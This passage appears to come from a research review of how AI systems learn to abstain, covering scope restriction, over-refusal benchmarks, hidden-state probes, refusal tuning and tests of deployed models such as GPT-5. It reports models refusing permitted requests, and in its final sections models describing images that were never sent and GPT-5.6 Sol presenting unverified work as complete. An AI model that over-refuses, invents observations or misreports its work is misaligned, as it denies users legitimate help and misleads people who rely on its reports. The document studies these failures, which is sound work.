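*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging some shifted images on the grounds that shifts range from harmless changes to artifacts that make the task impossible. Accuracy fell substantially on the artifacts it tested. This is a fair objection to a rule against ever flagging images from a familiar class. It also supports judging each input by how likely the system is to be wrong, which would mean flagging a ruined photograph and accepting a slightly foggy one.

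Newer versions of outlier exposure still involve compromises. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested one on 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 other ImageNet classes as the outliers. The new version raised accuracy on the known classes from 77.3% to 78.9% compared with the original method, and lowered the false positive rate at a standard threshold from 69% to 64%. But AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.808, so the new version was worse overall at separating known from unfamiliar inputs.

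An extra "other" label has a similar weakness. In another experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a classifier learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly labeled bottles and cans "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on more than two kinds of outlier would probably help. Still, the classifier seems to have sorted new things by which training class they most resembled, rather than by whether they were keyboards or porcupines.

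### Restricting a language model to its task

Companies often want a language model to do one job and decline everything else. This is a good test of how far a model extends a boundary it learned from examples. It is not quite honest abstention, though, because a shopping assistant that declines to write a poem may be able to write one.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared six ways of setting such a boundary:

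- **System prompt.** Standing instructions name the allowed tasks and tell the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The other five methods also use this prompt.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to allowed requests and on the refusal for off-limits ones.
- **Preference training.** The model sees both an answer and a refusal for each request, and learns to prefer the right one.
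- **Probe.** A small separate network reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to let the request through.
- **Circuit Breakers.** Training keeps the model's internal activity the same on allowed requests and pushes it in an unrelated direction on off-limits ones.
- **Fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.**

In one experiment, the allowed requests covered six tasks, including judging reviews, summarizing and writing stories. The off-limits training examples covered two tasks, working out the result of a described function and solving simple math problems. The researchers then tested a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on two other kinds of request it should also have declined, question answering and a broad collection of general requests, such as recipes.

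| Method | Allowed requests refused | Off-limits kinds in training refused | New off-limits kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to refusal tuning, produced the pattern that the surface-cue view predicts. The model refused nearly all new examples of the two kinds of request it had trained on, but only 28% of requests of the two other kinds, down from 42% with the system prompt alone. Fine-tuning may have replaced a loose reading of the instructions with a narrower rule about functions and arithmetic. The drop is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two new kinds of request.

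Some of the requests the model answered may also have been reasonable to answer. One of the general requests was to write a letter to one's younger self, which a model allowed to write stories could fairly treat as part of its job. The 28% therefore probably understates how well the model followed the intended boundary.

The probe refused 91% of the new kinds but also 19% of allowed requests. Its false refusals seem to have varied widely between the six allowed tasks, which suggests that it misclassified particular tasks as off-limits rather than refusing too often on all of them. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that functions and math problems were allowed and the six language tasks were off-limits, the probe refused 93% of the new kinds and only 4% of allowed requests. Supervised fine-tuning, which now had six off-limits tasks to learn from instead of two, also did better, refusing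 52% of the new kinds.

Variety also helped in a more direct test. In an extended version of the study, when the researchers increased the number of off-limits tasks but kept the total number of training examples the same, supervised fine-tuning became much better at refusing new kinds of request. The number of examples mattered far less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128.

Variety alone did not teach models to make fine distinctions. The researchers also allowed only one summarization task and tested whether models would refuse other summarization requests. Supervised fine-tuning worked well only when the training set included examples of those other requests, while Circuit Breakers and the probe could work without them. Outlier exposure has the same difficulty with scenes outside a classifier's list.

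Circuit Breakers' high scores call for caution for a different reason: the researchers counted repetitive output as a refusal. When they asked for the letter to a younger self, the model wrote "words TV" over and over. Counting this as a refusal is sensible if the goal is to block a request, but repetition doesn't tell the user why there is no answer, so it is a poor substitute for saying "I can't help with that here".

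Prompts alone are not reliable on other models either. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested language models in many domains and several languages and found that none reliably declined requests outside its assigned purpose. Prompts that reminded the models of their purpose helped substantially.

### Rivers, the Nile and oceans

A developer may want a model to avoid a subject rather than a type of task. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) introduces a test for this called SELECT, built from 394 harmless concepts arranged in a tree. "Rivers", for example, sits below "water bodies" and above "the Nile". A model told to avoid rivers should decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about water bodies in general and about oceans, a sibling concept.

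The researchers used harmless concepts so that the models' existing safety training would not affect the results. They tested six models with up to five methods: plain instructions, instructions with worked examples, supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by preference training, and activation steering. Activation steering compares the model's internal activity on a question with a pattern for the concept and, if they match, adds a signal that makes the model refuse.

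On average, models refused narrower concepts 19 percentage points less often than the concept itself. The average hides very different kinds of error, as these results show:

| Model and method | Concept itself refused | Narrower concepts refused | Sibling and broader concepts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, worked examples | 76% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 100% | 80% | 5% |
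| Llama 3.1 8B, worked examples | 97% | 84% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 76% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, worked examples | 99% | 98% | 77% |

GPT-4o came closest to the intended boundary. Mistral drew its boundary too narrowly and Gemma drew its boundary far too widely.

Vasisht and colleagues tested whether models answer questions about the Nile, for example, because they don't know it is a river. They asked each model whether the narrower concept was an example of the broader one, and wrong answers could explain only about 35% of the missed refusals. In most of the other cases, the model could correctly say that one concept belonged to the other but did not apply this when deciding whether to refuse. How often a concept appeared in a large collection of training text also predicted the results poorly for most models and methods, so familiarity doesn't explain them well.

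Supervised fine-tuning lost only 7 points on narrower concepts, but this was only partly a test of transfer, because the training set contained as many questions about narrower concepts as about the concept itself. Fine-tuned models also refused more questions that they should have answered. Averaged over the four open models, they refused 79% of questions about narrower concepts and 31% of those about siblings and broader concepts, compared with 61% and 14% under activation steering. The gap between these rates was 49 points for fine-tuning and 47 for steering, so fine-tuning mostly made the models readier to refuse, and hardly better at telling which questions to refuse.

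Refusals spread more to related topics when the forbidden concept was narrow. For example, a model told to avoid one river may also decline questions about another. This is plausible because two rivers have much more in common than people and places do. Vasisht and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid terrorism might similarly start refusing questions about Islam.

Fine-tuned models did even worse with combined concepts, such as damage to rivers from nylon production. When such a concept was forbidden, they refused more than half of the questions about related subjects. They also refused questions about narrower subjects more often than questions about the forbidden subject itself (about 90% versus 83%), which suggests they had not learned the intended boundary.

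Some of the apparent spillover comes from the test. A model told to avoid explorers is still supposed to answer questions about the broader concept of people, but one of the sample questions about people asks for famous explorers, so the model would be right to decline it. The automatic check for refusals also wrongly counted about 9% of answers as refusals in a sample that the researchers labeled by hand. Neither problem seems large enough to account for Gemma's 77%.

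### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal has already appeared as a side effect of training. Models lost a little accuracy after training on unanswerable mathematics, and they stopped giving some correct answers after refusal tuning. Instructions can also cause it. *MARO* (2026) compares several systems that answer questions using passages they retrieve from Korean policy reports. One had strict instructions to refuse when the passages did not support an answer.

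Each test run had 10 unanswerable questions and 90 answerable ones. The strict system refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones, an over-refusal rate of about 20%. So only about a third of its refusals were appropriate.

In about half of the false refusals, the search had found supporting evidence but the system refused anyway, which the paper attributes to the strict instruction. In the rest, the search had missed the evidence, so the system had no support for an answer and refusing was honest. If only the first group counts as over-refusal, the rate falls to about 10%.

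Another system in the same comparison never refused outright. It usually responded to unanswerable questions by acknowledging that information was missing and then offering related information. This system looks well behaved if a grader counts such hedges as abstentions, but overconfident if the grader counts them as answers. It scored about 0.14 higher than the strict system on answerable questions, so the choice between the two depends on how much harm an unsupported answer would do.

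A test that labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable can also overstate over-refusal. Arora and colleagues raise this problem with AbstentionBench. Their model learned to abstain on mathematics problems that were too hard for it. These problems have answers, so AbstentionBench counts each abstention as a mistake, even though abstaining was honest. A fair measurement has to establish which questions the model could have answered, as Yang and colleagues did by testing their model before honesty training.

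*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) makes the errors easier to separate by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. The model can abstain in both versions. Abstaining on the first is over-refusal if the model could have picked the right option, and choosing any answer on the second is a failure to abstain. Because the question is the same in both versions, a model can't do well on both by reacting to the question's wording.

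### Telling a surface cue from reluctance

Where a model makes mistakes gives some idea of what it learned. A model that learned a surface cue should fail to refuse wherever the cue is absent, even when the reason to refuse is just as strong. The fine-tuned Mistral model fits this pattern. It refused requests about functions and arithmetic almost every time, but it answered most other off-limits requests and hardly ever refused an allowed one.

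A model that has simply become reluctant to answer should refuse more often on all questions, including those unrelated to its training examples. The strict policy-report system shows some of this, since it sometimes refused even when it had the evidence. An accuracy loss like ResNet-18's is a different problem, because the exposed classifier could no longer give some of the right answers, whereas a reluctant system withholds answers it could have given.

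False refusals alone don't establish reluctance, because a model that reacts to a cue such as the word "river" will also decline harmless questions that contain it. Testing for reluctance requires checking whether the false refusals cluster around inputs that resemble the forbidden ones. Gemma's 77% is ambiguous because the related questions in SELECT all concerned sibling or broader concepts. If Gemma also refused questions about jazz after a developer told it to avoid rivers, that would point to reluctance. If it answered those but refused questions about lakes and oceans, it would have learned a boundary around water instead of rivers.

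## Whether the model holds a signal that training can use

Training can make a model abstain on the right questions only if something in the model distinguishes those questions from the rest. The wording of a question provides part of that information. If the model's internal activity adds nothing more, even perfect training could only teach the model to judge questions by their wording. The model could learn that it usually answers questions about minor athletes wrongly, but it could not tell when it knows the answer to one of them.

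### Asking models about their own knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though the estimates were less well calibrated there. They also showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, report that models without instruction tuning were reasonably well calibrated at judging their own answers when the prompt included a few examples.

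Chaudhry and colleagues used this kind of self-assessment as a training target. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 whether each of its answers was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They corrected these probabilities using a small set of graded answers, converted them into phrases such as "highly unlikely", and trained the model to add the phrase to its answer. The phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the two collections used in training. They left a third collection, TruthfulQA, out of the training because the model's self-assessments on it were poorly calibrated even after correction. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, which resemble the associated errors described earlier in that both come from a strong but misleading link.

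*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that prompting alone did not produce good uncertainty estimates, but fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers did. It also found that one model could estimate the uncertainty of another, so such estimates may not depend on a model's access to its own state.

### Probes and the text-only control

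A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. They give the model many questions, record its hidden state just before each reply begins, and label each state by whether the reply was correct. The usual probe then estimates

probability of a correct reply = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the hidden state and w and b are the weights that the probe learns. The model itself does not change.

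A probe can score well even if the hidden state contains nothing about the model's knowledge. Suppose a model answers 80% of film questions correctly and 20% of sports questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic will predict success with 80% accuracy. The control is a second predictor that is given only the question text. If it also reaches 80% and the probe reaches 88%, only the extra eight points can count as evidence that the hidden state adds information.

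Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such a control from a text model with only 22.7 million parameters, which could recognize a question's topic and type but had almost no factual knowledge. On ParaRel, the collection of factual questions used for R-Tuning, this control predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89.

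When Seo and colleagues tested both predictors on topics absent from their training data, the text model's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. Topic therefore accounted for much of the probe's original score, but the probe's lead over the text model grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. On new topics, R-Tuning made a model decline half of the ParaRel questions it could have answered, perhaps partly because refusal tuning had taught it which topics it usually got wrong. That knowledge would have been useless on topics it hadn't seen.

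Seo and colleagues also object to using SelfAware, the dataset behind much of the evidence for transfer, as a test of self-knowledge. Its labels are the same for every model. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable regardless of what a model has learned about mountains. A model that is good at interpreting questions could therefore score well without any information about itself.

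### How much Llama and Qwen add

Kazei (2026) makes the most detailed use of the control for language models that abstain, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei's test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, which a Google Gemini model generated along with the reference answers. Some questions are about well-known facts, some are about obscure facts that were probably in the models' training text, and the rest are about events after the training text ends.

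The obscure questions keep a probe from predicting errors just by detecting the year. If the test had only easy old questions and questions about recent events, nearly every wrong answer would concern a recent date, and text features alone identified the questions about recent events with about 95% accuracy. Adding obscure questions, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, means that an early date no longer implies a correct answer.

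Kazei ran small models from three companies, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, on this test and on samples from two larger collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. The main comparison on the larger collections is between Llama and Qwen. Kazei compared each probe with four predictors that had no access to the hidden state. One used the words in the question, and the others used features such as its length, the year it mentions and, where available, its subject and expected difficulty. The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the best predictor. Choosing the best of many layers gives the probe a small advantage, which was about 0.6 points when Kazei shuffled the labels.

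The first probes were trained to separate correct answers from everything else, including refusals. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals instead of upcoming mistakes. Kazei removed the refusals and trained new probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones. All of these tests used equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would score 50%.

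| Model and questions | Margin with refusals included | Text-only accuracy, refusals removed | Probe accuracy, refusals removed | Margin, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 24.9 points | 61.6% | 82.4% | 20.8 points |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 21.3 points | 56.5% | 74.2% | 17.7 points |
| Qwen, PopQA | 4.4 points | 75.9% | 79.2% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 9.6 points | 60.0% | 69.4% | 9.4 points |

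About 83% of Llama's margin remained on both collections. This percentage is approximate because the two sets of margins rely on different grading methods. But Llama kept its lead over Qwen when Kazei used the same method throughout. Llama's hidden state thus contains information about whether an attempted answer will be right, and simple features of the question don't provide it.

The results only partly support Kazei's conclusion that Llama's state is much richer in this information than Qwen's and that a weaker text-only baseline does not explain the gap. On PopQA with refusals removed, the two probes were only about three points apart. Most of the 17-point difference in margins there comes from the text-only predictors, which did far better at predicting Qwen's successes than Llama's. On TriviaQA, the probes account for more than half of the difference.

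The text predictors for Llama also had fewer examples to learn from, which could have weakened them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen model with almost exactly as many PopQA examples had a margin of only 5.8 points. That model is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, so size does not explain the gap either.

Llama's signal also transferred best between collections. Kazei trained probes on one collection and tested them on the other two without further adjustment. Llama's probes kept 81% of their average lead over a predictor that always chooses the more common label. The Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that predictor on average.

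Kazei suggests that these differences come from training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If this is the cause, abstention training can strengthen the signal as well as use it. However, the models differ in many other ways, and a proper test would change only this stage within one model family.

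### Stronger readers of the question

Kazei used simple text predictors and acknowledges that a better one might extract more from the questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates this problem in models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Before an answer had appeared in the text, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether it would be right. But a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text did better than simpler text predictors, and across questions, predictions from the hidden states did not beat every text predictor.

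In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

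These two figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would score about the same as both models. If neither model learned much about which questions Llama would miss, the comparison can't show an advantage for self-prediction.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain another way such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict one model's success from its own hidden states or from another model's on the same question. The two kinds of probe usually performed about equally well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer will usually be right about Llama too.

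Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics problems, they had no advantage. This fits the idea that a model's state reflects whether it has retrieved a particular fact, whereas any capable reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is. However, the probes read the state before the model began working on a problem, so they could not detect anything it learned while working.

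*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested hidden states against a stronger baseline, which combined the question with the model's answer, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models recalled cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement because the identifiers in the answer were nearly enough to predict an error. Token probabilities also come from the model's internal state, so this baseline already includes some of the signal that Kazei and Ashuach and colleagues measured. The small gains suggest that a developer who has all these outputs needs the hidden states less, but the model could still hold a signal beyond what the question reveals.

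### What a probe reveals about awareness

If a probe beats a strong text-only control, the hidden state contains information about the outcome that a simple classifier can extract. This doesn't mean the model uses that information. The probe learned what to look for from graded answers that researchers provided, and the model may have no link between that pattern and saying "I don't know". For example, the Polish models described earlier distinguished invented athletes from famous ones internally but almost never refused.

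Even a signal that affects a model's behavior may have little to do with knowledge. On Kazei's own test, a probe was 89% accurate at predicting whether Qwen was about to refuse or make a mistake, 7.4 points better than the text-only predictors. Nearly all of the refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found that the ten tokens the probe's direction favored most were all versions of "as", so the probe had apparently learned to detect the upcoming phrase.

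Kazei then added this direction to the hidden state on 30 questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly. At a moderate strength, 97% of the replies opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with those words had about the same effect. Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left almost all correct answers intact. The direction controlled how a reply began but had little effect on whether the model knew the answer.

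The date in the question seems to have triggered these refusals. All 147 were for questions about events after the training text ended, while Qwen refused none of the obscure older questions, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong. A model may therefore have learned only a surface cue even when a probe gives a positive result and an intervention changes the model's behavior. Llama's margin on right and wrong answers is better evidence of self-knowledge because the target is whether the answer is true, and no opening phrase determines that.

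A weak result measured before the model answers doesn't rule out self-knowledge either. Kazei cites earlier work that found information about truth concentrated in the words of the answer, so a model might detect a mistake only after starting to make it.

Fine-tuning can link "I don't know" to a difference in the hidden state that the model doesn't yet act on, but it may instead link the phrase to another signal that is easier to learn.

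### Refusals that share machinery

One such signal is a general tendency to refuse. Son and colleagues looked for it by comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety on 213 sets of matched questions. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average hidden state on questions the model should answer from the average on questions it should refuse. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. Identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

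A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Differences between the two kinds of refusal became pronounced in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and knowledge refusals with words such as "presently". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

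This is good evidence of a shared mechanism for refusing, but weaker evidence that models can detect when they lack knowledge. The knowledge questions were about fictional or unverifiable things. Matching the topics and sentence structure removes many cues, but invented names remain in the text, so a predictor given only the text might also recognize many of these questions.

Son and colleagues also trained models from three families to make both kinds of refusal. The knowledge training came from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, and the safety training taught models to refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that merely look dangerous. The order mattered a great deal, as these results for Llama-3-8B show:

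| Training | Right / wrong / refused on TriviaQA | Harmless requests refused | Score on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63% / 20% / 17% | 26% | 63% |
| Knowledge only | 52% / 9% / 40% | 60% | 66% |
| Safety only | 49% / 19% / 32% | 12% | 57% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% / 12% / 30% | 15% | 62% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% / 8% / 50% | 75% | 47% |

When safety training came first, the model refused half of the trivia questions and three-quarters of the harmless requests. The extra refusals hardly made its remaining trivia answers more reliable, since about 16% of them were wrong, compared with 17% when knowledge training came first. The Qwen and Gemma models also refused many more harmless requests when safety training came first.

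Son and colleagues think that when safety training comes first, it suppresses answers broadly before knowledge training can make refusals more selective. The table suggests another possible cause. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 60%. Safety training corrected this when it came second, but when it came first, no later stage did so. This doesn't explain why the score on exam questions fell to 47%, lower than after either kind of training alone, so the two stages probably also interfered with each other.

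### Training on the clear cases

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoDe, a method that uses a probe to choose the examples for refusal tuning. The paper starts from the problem, described earlier, that sorting questions by a single attempt misclassifies lucky guesses and slips.

GeoDe has four steps:

1. Ask the model 10,000 trivia questions and train a probe to predict which ones it gets right.
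2. Run the probe on the remaining training questions and measure how far each hidden state lies from the probe's dividing line, where w·x + b = 0.
3. Keep the quarter of the questions farthest from the line and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the correct answer where the probe predicts success and on "I don't know" where it predicts failure.

The distance is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For example, if the hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the state (3, 4) would be 4 units from the line and the state (1, 0.6) only 0.08. The probe would assign the first question a nearly 100% chance of success and the second a 60% chance, so GeoDe would keep the first and discard the second. In the actual data, the probe performed close to chance on the questions nearest the line, with an AUROC below 0.6.

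An and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on new questions from TriviaQA and three other collections. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a model answers questions it could already answer with how well it abstains on those it could not. The table compares ordinary refusal tuning, refusal tuning that uses the probe's predictions as labels, and the version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question.

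| Test questions | Llama3-8B: ordinary / probe labels / GeoDe | Qwen3-8B: ordinary / probe labels / GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as training) | 74.4 / 75.7 / 77.1 | 75.0 / 73.3 / 77.6 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 58.7 / 62.5 / 64.0 | 58.7 / 59.4 / 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 / 64.5 / 68.3 | 59.3 / 58.5 / 59.8 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 25.4 / 22.6 / 30.7 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.7 |

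GeoDe beat ordinary refusal tuning by about five points on each new collection for Llama, and by less than three for Qwen. Using the probe's labels without discarding any questions gave inconsistent results, so much of the improvement seems to come from dropping unclear questions. But ordinary refusal tuning is a weak baseline. On Natural Questions, simply telling the models to abstain when uncertain worked as well as refusal tuning for Llama and slightly better for Qwen.

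Discarding unclear cases doesn't require access to hidden states. An and colleagues asked Qwen each training question ten times and kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time. This method scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, within two points of GeoDe, and matched or beat a second version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after a draft answer. The probe's advantage over repeated questioning is therefore small, although the probe needs less computation once trained. Researchers would need to select the clear cases with a text-only predictor and compare the results to find out whether the hidden state contributes anything here beyond the question.

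A method can also raise the reliability score while losing more right answers than it prevents wrong ones. In another test, An and colleagues gave a model passages that contained the answer. With ordinary refusal tuning, the model gave 61.0% right answers and 11.8% wrong ones. The second version of GeoDe raised the reliability score from 63.7 to 69.3, but reduced right answers to 55.8% and wrong ones to 9.2%. It lost two right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer matters more than keeping two right ones.

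GeoDe helped Qwen abstain on unanswerable questions mainly when the subject was unfamiliar. Abstention on questions about invented entities rose from 78% with ordinary refusal tuning to 95% with GeoDe, but on questions that contradict common sense it stayed at about 68%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts give models an illusion of knowledge. If so, the clear cases taught Qwen to recognize unfamiliar subjects more than to recognize unanswerable questions about familiar ones.

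## What happens in deployed language models

Most of the training experiments so far used small open models and one or two kinds of unanswerable question. AI companies train their commercial models on far more material, and OpenAI has taught some of its models to admit failure. If that training generalizes, these models should also abstain in situations it did not cover.

### GPT-5 and impossible tasks

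Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave its reasoning version tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three settings in which earlier reasoning models had often misled users. In coding tasks, the model could not succeed because of an obstacle such as a missing network connection. In search tasks, OpenAI switched off the tools or made them return error codes. In the third setting, it removed important content from users' requests, so that a question might refer to a missing image. Like shuffled questions, these tasks have no right answer, but unlike shuffled questions, they are fluent and realistic.

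OpenAI then compared the model with o3, its previous reasoning model. For the first three tests in the table, a failure is a reply that a classifier labeled deceptive, such as an answer about a chart the model never received. For AbstentionBench, a failure is an answer to a question on which the model should abstain.

| Test | o3 failures | GPT-5 failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
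| Web searches with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely match the three training settings. OpenAI's example of the third setting is a question about a missing image. AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions, and GPT-5 improved least there. The surface-cue view predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that a missing image is easier to notice than a false premise.

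GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many ways besides this training. OpenAI trained it to browse more effectively and to make fewer factual errors when relying on memory. Outsiders would need a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks to tell how much of each improvement came from those tasks. None of the four figures measures over-refusal.

### What AbstentionBench measures

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which at least some questions call for abstention. The final version draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For three of the datasets, they copied mathematics and science problems and removed the background information, leaving only the final question. OpenAI did something similar when it removed content from users' requests to train GPT-5, so part of AbstentionBench resembles that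 training too. The gain in recall from 0.44 to 0.53 may therefore overstate how well the training transferred to new kinds of question.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies whether each reply abstains. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention includes replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question, so a reply can count as abstention without containing the words "I don't know".

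Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all older than GPT-5. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a collection of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on the medical questions in MediQ. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Model size made no difference on RefusalBench either. More capable models therefore aren't necessarily better at abstaining, so GPT-5's improvement probably comes partly from training aimed at abstention.

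### Reasoning that ends in an answer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from, even though reasoning models can check a question for missing information before they reply. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When the researchers gave one of the reasoning models more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same on one collection of mathematics problems and fell on another.

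The models often invented the missing detail and then solved the problem. Sometimes their reasoning expressed uncertainty but their final answer did not. Counting uncertainty in the reasoning as abstention raised recall but lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to question its own work. So a phrase such as "wait, this isn't given" is not a reliable sign that a question is unanswerable.

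Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training. Training on example replies and then on people's preferences improved abstention in most scenarios, but recall on questions with missing context fell sharply during the first stage. They suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. OpenAI's impossible tasks add a reward for recognizing that there is no answer to check, which that kind of training lacks. GPT-5's improvement over o3 on AbstentionBench suggests that reasoning training doesn't have to keep making abstention worse.

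But a gap between a model's reasoning and its reply can persist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools in which GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading model, recognized in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable. In some cases it planned to tell the user, yet its final reply could still present unverified work as complete. More training in detecting problems may not help a model that has already detected them. It needs training to report what it detects to the user.

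### Images that nobody sent

A test by Stanford researchers found that models handled missing images worse than OpenAI's test had suggested. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, license plates and paintings, and sent them to commercial models without any images. They counted a reply as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

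Deployed models sometimes describe images they were never given. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report that found no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a nonexistent photograph of a crowd. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini for a diagnosis from missing medical images, its most common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

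Stanford's 60% and OpenAI's 9% are compatible because they measure different things. Stanford's figure is an average over many models and subjects, whereas OpenAI tested one model on questions about charts. Asadi and colleagues also included versions of the GPT models with reasoning turned off. Their scoring was stricter too, since a reply that avoided the question without mentioning the image would count as a mirage but might not count as deceptive under OpenAI's scoring. Still, GPT-5 invented an X-ray report, which is the behavior OpenAI trained it to avoid, so its success with charts did not extend to every kind of image.

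The problem got worse when Asadi and colleagues added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, although a model that checked for evidence should have become more likely to detect that there was none. In the companies' own chat apps, models pointed out the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. A failed upload could have the same effect if the app still indicates to the model that the user attached a file.

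Ordinary training does little to make models check whether an image is there. On six benchmarks, leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the text of chest X-ray questions, and it outscored both the leading image models and radiologists.

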